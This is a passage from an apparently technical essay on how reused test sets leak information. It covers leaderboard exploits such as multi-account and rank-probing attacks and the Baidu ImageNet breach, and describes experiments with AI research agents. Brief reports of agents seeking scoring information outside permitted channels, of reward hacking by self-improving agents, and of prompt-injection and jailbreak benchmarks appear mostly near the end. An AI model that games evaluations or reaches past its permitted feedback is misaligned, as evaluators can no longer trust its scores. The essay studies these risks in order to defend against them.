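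The same problem arises when one developer opens several accounts. The Ladder reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a step of η, which protects the holdout by limiting each account to about 1/η updates. With M accounts, the developer can receive about M/η. Zheng shows that the number of items needed for an error of ε then grows in proportion to M/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an error of ten percentage points, using ten accounts instead of one raises the number of items needed from roughly 1,000 to 10,000. A developer who opens a new account for every submission gets a score every time, so the Ladder protects the holdout no better than an ordinary leaderboard.

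An attacker with two accounts can defeat a leaderboard that shows only exact ranks. In an attack Zheng describes, account A submits a random list of labels and account B submits the same list with one label changed. The ranks show which version is better. The attacker then uses the lower-ranked account to submit the better list with one more label changed, trying different changes until that account takes the lead. By repeating this, the attacker can reach a perfect score without seeing any scores. Zheng concludes that a leaderboard should show ties between submissions whose scores are close.

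Blum and Hardt offer two ways to build a full leaderboard from the Ladder. An organiser can run one copy for each team, which assumes that nobody holds several accounts, or one copy for each rank, which does not need that assumption.

### Caps on competition platforms

Most competition hosts limit the rate of submissions instead of the total. Kaggle allowed five a day in the screening contest that Whitehill attacked. AIcrowd set the same limit in a contest where a participant, AmaurySu, asked for 15 or 20 a day in *about the number of submission*. AmaurySu's model scored over 90% on home-made validation data but around 70% on the test, and five attempts a day made it hard to find out why. The organiser replied that the limit was low by design, because more attempts to close that gap would end in overfitting to the test set.

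In one contest, DrivenData limited participants to three submissions in seven days. The host said this was to prevent overfitting, after a participant named Motoki asked for more submissions and another guessed that the host was short of computing power. The host added that everyone could run as many tests as they liked on their own machines.

Daily caps slow leakage but don't limit the total. Five scores a day come to 450 over a 90-day contest, far more than any formula would permit for a few thousand items, and Whitehill needed only 98 submissions for a perfect score. SIGNATE's *If an error occurs during the evaluation of my submission* mentions that some of its contests instead set a limit for the whole duration, which is closer to a real budget.

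Kaggle's stronger protection is the private part of the test set, which it holds back for the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that one team in a contest on Higgs boson data adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, led the public ranking, and finished eighth on the private one. The public scores had misled people throughout the contest, but the prizes were based on the private set.

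### The ImageNet breach

The ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition contest, allowed two submissions to its test server per week. In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November and mid-May, including more than 40 within five days in March (ImageNet, 2015). The rule would have allowed one team about 48 submissions in that period. The extra submissions roughly doubled the worst-case margin, since it grows with the square root of the number of answers.

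The organisers said this mattered because a team that tests many similar models can pick the one that scored best by luck, and can use the test data to choose its next line of research. They declared the results not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu to stay away from the server and the challenge for 12 months, because any work built on those results would keep the advantage. According to AIwire (2015), Baidu's inquiry found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and the company dismissed the leader.

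*A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, a blog post, quotes the team's first defense, which was that a paper with five authors was entitled to about 260 submissions, at two per person per week. The post objects that this reading would reward large groups and that no other team seems to have shared it. The argument is weak, but the rule could have ruled it out by stating whether the limit applied to each person, each team, or each company together with everyone it works with.

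### What ARC Prize changed

The ARC benchmark ran into the same trouble without anyone breaking a rule. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) traces the roughly 10,000 scores reported on the benchmark's 100 private tasks to four competitions between 2020 and 2024. If each score could take 101 values, the bound on the error passes 100 points after 43 scores, so it was useless for nearly all of the 10,000. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the risk builds up across teams because participants can infer what the hidden tasks are like by watching which changes to a system move its score.

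ARC Prize's organisers responded with new tasks and separate sets for interim and final scoring. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 120 "semi-private" tasks supplied the interim scores for the 2025 contest and another 120 decided the final ranking. The contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and none of the interim scores came from the final tasks.

This removes the leakage from one contest's interim scores to its final ranking. A test of 120 tasks is still imprecise, so the winning score of 24% has a standard error of about 3.9 points. The protection also doesn't last indefinitely. The organisers planned to run the contest on this benchmark again in 2026, with the earlier winners' code open to all. If the final tasks stay the same, the account should include the 2025 final scores as answers already given to the 2026 entrants.

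Commercial language models pose a further difficulty, since testing them usually means sending the prompts to the company that made them. The policy in force in late 2026, ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, deals with this as follows:

- Model providers must agree not to retain the test data, and the foundation keeps web search switched off, because a search query could carry a task onto the internet.
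- Providers should not treat the test as a development tool or expect repeated rounds of feedback.
- The foundation compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. It accepts outside submissions only if the two agree within a stated range, which is 3 points for the second version of the benchmark and 10 for the first.
- It releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.
- It can strike out results, say publicly that it has done so, and bar the party responsible, permanently if need be.

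The policy doesn't set a fixed number of queries. The foundation limits exposure by choosing which models to test, and otherwise relies on agreements, monitoring and replacement. That may be the best arrangement available to a small nonprofit with powerful test-takers, but nobody can compute a margin of error from it.

### Information that escapes the count

A budget in bits covers the answers that the evaluator meant to give. Developers can learn about a holdout in other ways:

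- An error message may name the prompt on which a run stopped, which on 2,000 prompts is worth up to 11 bits. If such a message could appear after any submission, the evaluator has to allow for it in the price of every answer. Reporting a crash as a plain failure avoids this. SIGNATE at least counts a submission that ends in an error against the limit.
- A log of verdicts by item carries up to 2,000 bits per model, or more than 200 times the budget worked out at the start of this section.
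- A reply that takes longer when a person has to review a borderline result tells the developer that the model was close to the pass mark.
- Published analyses can describe the items. In a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes, according to Sculley and colleagues, a research paper contained summary statistics and a graph of the test data, and a few teams found it and used it.
- File details can give answers away. In a contest on detecting signals from space, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the timestamps in place.
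- Staff who have read the failures may later advise the developer or go to work for it. ARC Prize Foundation requires people with an interest in a lab to withdraw from decisions about testing it, which protects the decisions more than the items.
- The items, or close relatives of them, may already be in the training data.

The last of these is hard to rule out. When the ARC organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ARC data is well represented in the model's training data, but say they cannot measure how much it helped. The public tasks alone could explain the numbering. But they argue that heavy training on public tasks can inflate private scores, even without a leak from the private set, if the public and private tasks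 are very similar.

AI agents have also sought scoring information outside the permitted channel, as the evaluator METR reported in August 2026.

Some of these leaks can still be entered in the account. If an engineer reveals which of ten hazards a model failed on, the evaluator can record 3.3 bits and continue, as long as the rule for such entries allows for every remark the engineer might have made. A leaked file of prompts can't be handled this way, because a developer can train on the items themselves, and no number of bits accounts for that. Sculley and colleagues would treat any test as leaked once somebody has shared it online or sent it to a model over a network. By that standard, the semi-private ARC tasks count as leaked after their first use. The standard seems too strict for an evaluator with enforceable agreements and few prompts to spare, but it is a sensible default for one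 who has neither such agreements nor the means to check compliance.

### When to retire a test

The simplest rule is to stop when the next answer would exceed the remaining budget of bits. At that point, Renggli and colleagues' tool sends the team an alarm and no longer treats the old test set as valid for another model. The evaluator should also write down in advance any other grounds for retiring a test, because retiring it when a favoured model has just failed means choosing the test by its results.

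Exposure of the items is one such ground, and a change in the relation between practice scores and hidden scores is another. ARC Prize Foundation watches for a narrowing gap between scores on its public tasks and its semi-private ones. It reasons that developers have long had access to the public tasks, so the semi-private set may have leaked if its scores start to resemble the public ones. The sign is ambiguous, because the gap also narrows when models approach a perfect score on both. A third ground is that the population has changed, for instance because users have found new ways of asking for forbidden help. Counting the bits revealed will not detect this change, and Renggli and colleagues list it among the things their tool cannot detect.

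When the budget runs out, the evaluator can add to the test instead of replacing it, but only if the existing items are still secret. At a tolerance of five points, each extra pass-or-fail answer requires 139 new prompts, drawn from the same population and scored together with the old ones. Ten more answers therefore require about 1,390 new prompts. A new test that allowed ten answers would need about 2,120, because it would have to cover ordinary sampling error from scratch.

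Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out that many biomedical challenges use data that no one can easily collect again, such as the records of a clinical trial. An evaluator who can't add new data has to use the query budget slowly from the beginning, and might keep part of the data unqueried for a final decision.

Renggli and colleagues hand a retired test to the developers, who can read the items, study the failures and tune against them as much as they like. This regularly adds realistic items to the practice set, and developers who expect the release have less reason to press for details while the test is live.

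Some contests do not need a query budget because they collect the test items or their labels after submissions close. In the Konwinski Prize, which tests whether AI systems can fix reported faults in software, the organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then score them on faults reported in the meantime. In a contest on protein function, 1,625 teams made predictions about proteins whose functions no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored them months later against newly published findings. Earlier feedback cannot have leaked anything about items or labels that did not yet exist. However, scores arrive months later, which is a drawback for a developer waiting to release a model.

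## What limited feedback costs and protects in practice

Withholding exact scores protects a holdout, but it could also leave developers with worse models. Bertran and colleagues measured this effect in June 2026 with AI agents acting as developers. Each agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, edited a training program, trained a model, submitted it and used the feedback to decide what to try next. Some agents received exact scores, while others learned only whether the model had beaten the best so far and were limited to 50 submissions and seven improvements, as in the earlier example.

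The agents worked on eight tasks: predicting income from census records, classifying simulated gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying CIFAR-10 images, classifying ImageNet images, training an image generator, modelling text, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. A second hidden set, from which the agents got no feedback, measured the models' true performance. Over three runs per condition, the one-bit agents matched or slightly beat the others on this set in all eight tasks.

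Bertran and colleagues also computed 95% intervals for the five classification tasks from the number of possible histories. The table gives the wider side of the interval for the final model.

| Task | Holdout items | Final holdout accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 point |
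| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

Accuracy on the holdout and on the unseen set differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the computed intervals in all five tasks.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that one bit of feedback, better or worse, was enough because the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies with large effects. The large holdouts must also have helped. At 94% accuracy on 5,000 items, the standard error is 0.34 points, compared with 1.5 points for a violation rate of 5% on 200 safety prompts. On the 200-prompt test, an agent that is told only "improved" can't tell a lucky gain of one prompt from a real gain of ten. The agents also had plenty of training data, so they could have held some back and measured exact scores on it.

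The agents that saw exact scores did not visibly overfit either, so the experiment does not show that one-bit feedback prevented overfitting. It does show that one-bit feedback reduced performance little, if at all, though three runs per condition could miss a small reduction. Only the task of predicting people's preferences is close to alignment work, since it trains a reward model, which developers use to steer a chatbot's behaviour. The intervals do not cover this task because its log-loss has no upper limit.

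### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues think the agents with exact scores avoided overfitting because successful strategies can be described briefly. A strategy that takes only a few words to specify can't contain much information about particular holdout items, however many scores the agent saw while developing it. They tested this as follows.

1. An agent works with exact scores for up to several hundred rounds.
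2. Whenever it sets a new record, another agent reads its log and summarises the strategy in at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
3. A fresh agent receives the summary and the training data, but no code, no log and no access to the holdout. It trains a model from these.
4. The reproduction succeeds if its holdout score is within 5% of the original, in relative terms.

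The fresh agents succeeded for 38 of 41 record-setting models. Doubling the summary to 64 tokens did not change the total. One text model used about 30 non-standard settings, and it kept its performance with a 16-token summary but not with an eight-token one. With a blank summary, fresh agents did only about as well as the first agent had on its first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

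The test is loose, though. For a model with 94% accuracy, the 5% tolerance is 4.7 points, more than any gap seen in the one-bit runs. The formal guarantee is even weaker, with a margin of almost 20 points on 5,000 items, because messages of up to 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 count as about 548 bits. Bertran and colleagues note that this count treats every string of tokens as equally likely, whereas real summaries use a much smaller set of technical terms.

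### Using failed reproduction as an audit

If a model's advantage comes from details of the holdout, a fresh agent should not be able to reproduce it from a summary. To check this, Bertran and colleagues deliberately made agents overfit. They gave the agents the labelled holdout items and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". On several tasks they also shrank the holdout, to as few as 200 images, and on two they added wrong labels. The agents then trained on the holdout. Of 102 record-setting models, 38 did more than 10% better, in relative terms, on the holdout than on the unseen set.

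Fresh agents given summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of these 38 models. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

An evaluator could turn this into an audit of a model that is about to be approved:

1. Before testing starts, fix the length of the summary and the largest drop in score to tolerate.
2. Have someone outside the developer's team write the summary from the development log, leaving out anything about particular test items.
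3. Give the summary and the training data to a fresh agent or team that has never received answers from the holdout.
4. Score the rebuilt model on the holdout in private. If it does much worse than the original, test the original on new items before approving it.

The summary should also leave out random seeds. If an agent trains a hundred copies of a model and keeps the luckiest, a fresh agent given the same seed might rebuild that model. An evaluator should also set the tolerance in percentage points rather than as a relative value. For a violation rate of 5%, a relative tolerance of 5% is only 0.25 percentage points, or half a standard error on 2,000 prompts.

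A failed reproduction justifies a closer look but doesn't prove overfitting. If 5% of audited models were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, only about 36% of the flagged models would be overfitted. The agents deliberately overfitted by training on the items themselves, which is a form of contamination, so it is unclear whether the audit would catch the smaller gaps that can build up from score feedback alone.

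The audit's main expense is retraining. Most of the models in these experiments took five to ten minutes to train, but few evaluators could repeat the full training of a leading language model. The audit therefore suits changes made late in development, such as a new set of safety examples. After a successful audit, an evaluator with a large enough holdout could approve the rebuilt model instead of the original, because the description-length bound applies to it directly.

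### Old tests and fresh copies

Researchers looked for overfitting on reused test sets well before AI agents did machine learning research. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) recounts that well-known models had error rates as much as 10–15% higher on the new sets. This was probably because the new images were harder, not because years of reuse had led to overfitting. A comparable change appeared for models that predated ImageNet and so could not have fitted its test set. Models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, even though the newest models had had the most opportunity to overfit.

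Kaggle contests avoid this problem because the public and final scores come from the same population. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two in more than a hundred contests, also in 2019, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the company's first 15 years, likewise found that public and final scores usually move together, though with considerable variance. Exceptions include the Higgs boson contest, where the public leader finished eighth. But according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, a resampling study of that contest found that the winner's position was solid and that only second and third place could have been swapped.

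These results are more reassuring about rankings than about absolute scores. A researcher can keep using ImageNet to find out which image classifier is better. But a safety evaluator who requires a violation rate below 5% needs the measured rate itself to be accurate, and a carefully made new set of prompts could shift it by several points even without any overfitting.

### Why overfitting falls short of the bounds

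The bounds allow for a developer who combines lucky guesses as efficiently as possible, which ordinary developers don't do. They may react only to clear improvements, as the Ladder forces them to, and luck helps less on tests with many possible answers. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation, that most models make the same mistakes.

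In a pairwise comparison of 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average. If models with the same accuracies had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. Shared mistakes leave a developer less to gain from picking the model with the higher score, as is also the case with variants of one model.

If the 100 equally good variants in the earlier example are independent and each has a violation rate of 5%, any two get different verdicts on 9.5% of prompts, and the best-scoring one looks about 1.2 points better than it is. If each pair differs on only 2% of prompts, the overestimate falls to about 0.6 points.

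Similarity between models also improves the bounds, but not by much when the models are fixed in advance. For 50,000 ImageNet images and a margin of one point, Mania and colleagues calculate that the ordinary union bound covers 257,397 models. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so for a fixed number of models the same improvement would narrow the margin by only about 4%.

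Similarity between models can reduce error more when submissions are adaptive. If every model a developer might have submitted resembles one in a much smaller collection, the error after k exact scores on n test examples can grow as k^(1/4)/√n, the same rate as with added noise, instead of √(k/n). But an evaluator can hardly check this condition, because it includes models the developer never built.

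Another hypothesis, from Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt, is that researchers make little use of old results, so information about the test set fades. Arora and Zhang find this interesting but "ultimately untestable", and prefer to estimate how much information a finished model could contain.

### The shortest description of a model

Arora and Zhang imagine an expert referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was created, then slept like Rip van Winkle until now. They ask how many bits it would take to tell this referee how to reproduce a new model. The referee knows nothing learned from the test set, so any such information in the model must come from the description. If k bits are enough, the model is one of at most 2ᵏ that the referee could have built, and the union bound applies.

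The referee would understand "train with momentum 0.9", because momentum was a standard technique before ImageNet. Batch normalisation came later and may have become popular because it raised test scores, so the description has to explain it in full. Arora and Zhang wrote such descriptions for two ImageNet models and counted one bit per character of English. A prediction counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the model's top five guesses.

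| Model | Measured error | With AlexNet known: bits | Upper limit on true error | Without AlexNet: bits | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 | 7.39% | 729 | 8.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 | 8.08% | 741 | 9.55% |

The length of the description of AlexNet, an influential model from 2012, depends on whether its designers had already used the test set. All the limits are still informative. An exact score on 50,000 images nominally carries 15.6 bits, so 426 bits correspond to only 27 exact scores, even though the field had used ImageNet in tens of thousands of papers.

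The size of the test set matters a great deal. If a model with a 426-bit description produced violations on 5% of 2,000 safety prompts, we could conclude from the same formula only that its true violation rate was below about 30%.

The 32-token summaries of Bertran and colleagues look far shorter, but the fresh agents that read them had already been trained on material from the period when researchers were using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Claude can read the two words "batch normalisation" and supply the rest from training. Some of what researchers learned from those test sets may therefore be part of its general knowledge, which the length of the summaries doesn't measure. A private holdout created after the agent's training ended would not have this problem.

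### When agents' scores are mostly noise

On MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle contests, earlier research agents did worse the longer they ran. If they had chosen their final entry by its test score instead of their own validation score, the share of their runs that won medals would have been 9–13 percentage points higher. The usual explanation was overfitting to the validation data.

In *AIRA2*, a study from Meta, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) blame noise in the evaluation instead. The earlier agents measured and reported their own scores, often on a new random split of the data each time. A lucky split could put a mediocre solution at the top, and the search would then build on it. Faulty scoring code could have the same effect, and in one case it produced perfect scores and ruined the rest of the search.

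In their remedy, the evaluator splits the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring submissions and 10% for choosing the final entry. It hides the labels of the last two sets, computes every score itself, and never uses the last set to guide the search.

| Hours of search | Agents report their own scores | Evaluator scores on fixed hidden data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 | 56.8 | 71.8 |
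| 72 | 56.3 | 76.0 |

The numbers are average percentile ranks among the human entrants to 30 contests, with standard errors of about four points. Elsewhere the study reports a gain of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72 hours, slightly less than the gains calculated from the table.

A fixed split helps because luck affects two solutions' scores in much the same way when both are scored on the same items. Hambardzumyan and colleagues checked for overfitting by choosing the final entry with the reused data instead of the untouched data. This barely changed the results, which kept improving for the full 72 hours. The agents saw exact scores throughout, so the gain came from hidden, consistent scoring and not from coarser feedback. The comparison changed all four parts together, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting could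 still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

Telling agents about a hidden test can change what they do. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes twelve runs in which agents wrote software to divide recordings of Quran recitation. One paragraph about a held-out split was enough to end literal memorisation of the examples, though the agents' programs still differed in how well they handled rare events.

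### Agents that rewrite themselves

A loop that improves a research agent can overfit at two levels, because the agent works on tasks while the loop selects between versions of the agent. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues ran such a loop for eight days in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). An outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of an inner agent's code. Each working version attempted a set of research tasks, and the evaluator graded its solutions on data the version had never seen. The outer agent saw the exact grades, and a rewrite replaced the current version only if it scored higher.

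Seven rewrites did so, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Part of that rise may be luck, since the loop kept the highest of many noisy grades. Srikanth and colleagues therefore compared the original with the version from step 47 and the final version, from step 85, on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. Both later versions beat the original on all four. But the final version was best on only two, and the step 47 version was best on the other two, so the gains made after step 47 carried over only in part.

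The final code included a rule for avoiding lucky high scores. It lowered a candidate's score according to its distance from the median of the leading candidates. The rule never changed the candidates' order, so it had no effect on any choice. The loop had adopted it along with other changes that raised the grade.

The loop also seems to have reduced reward hacking, where the measured gain is not a real one, even though nobody had selected against it. The agents had to speed up small programs called kernels, and Srikanth and colleagues checked whether the speed-up survived when the kernel ran inside a real training program. Reward hacking fell from 55% of cases for the original agent to 39% and then 32%. The test had only 38 cases, so the last drop is a difference of three cases.

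### Alignment research with a scoring service

Two projects mentioned earlier let agents do alignment research by submitting repeatedly to a scoring service. Wen and colleagues allowed their agents unlimited submissions and returned an exact score for each. The agents were looking for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method scored 0.97. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods.

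The agents had optimised against that test, so results on other data are more informative. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming, adjusting only their settings. One worked in both fields and the other only in mathematics. They also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of the larger model's own knowledge.

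Some of the agents' tricks would also have worked on a fresh draw of test items. On the mathematics data, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could score well without using the weak model's labels. A bound on leakage does not protect against this shortcut, because it works across the whole population of items.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the other project, in which agents shared a leaderboard. For each of about 150 methods per failure, the service returned the exact improvement on three to five safety benchmarks and a pass or fail for general ability. With about 200 items per benchmark, the description-length bound on the error exceeds 100 points after 75 exact scores. The gains still held on a new benchmark for all ten failures.

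The gains did not carry over to other benchmarks when a team had only one to work on. In a test on prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a document hijack a model, the winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmark the agents had used. On two others from the same group, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams of eight agents working on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the winners' average change on three unfamiliar benchmarks was at most 0.03 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents had probably learned how one benchmark phrases its attacks, and new items of the same kind would not have exposed this.

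For two failures, Chen and colleagues also checked whether a higher place on the leaderboard meant a safer model. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the result from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
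| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers may have learned all they can from the benchmarks, that such small models may not get much safer, or that progress may be continuing too slowly to show up with four methods per failure. Luck may also have decided who came first. If the order near the top is a poor measure of safety, an evaluator could have withheld the score digits that decided it with little loss.

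Coarse feedback can miss a drop in performance, as the pass-or-fail check on general ability shows. A model failed only if its 95% confidence interval on some test lay entirely below the original model's. On the test of following precise instructions, such as a required format, scores fell for all ten reported models, and for half of them by 9.5 to 12 points, yet all ten passed. With 200 prompts, the check would only have caught a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. The private prompt-by-prompt comparison described earlier would have been more sensitive. If a model failed 30 prompts that the original passed, and passed 10 that the original failed, its score would be 10 points lower, and chance alone would produce a result that bad only about once in a thousand times.
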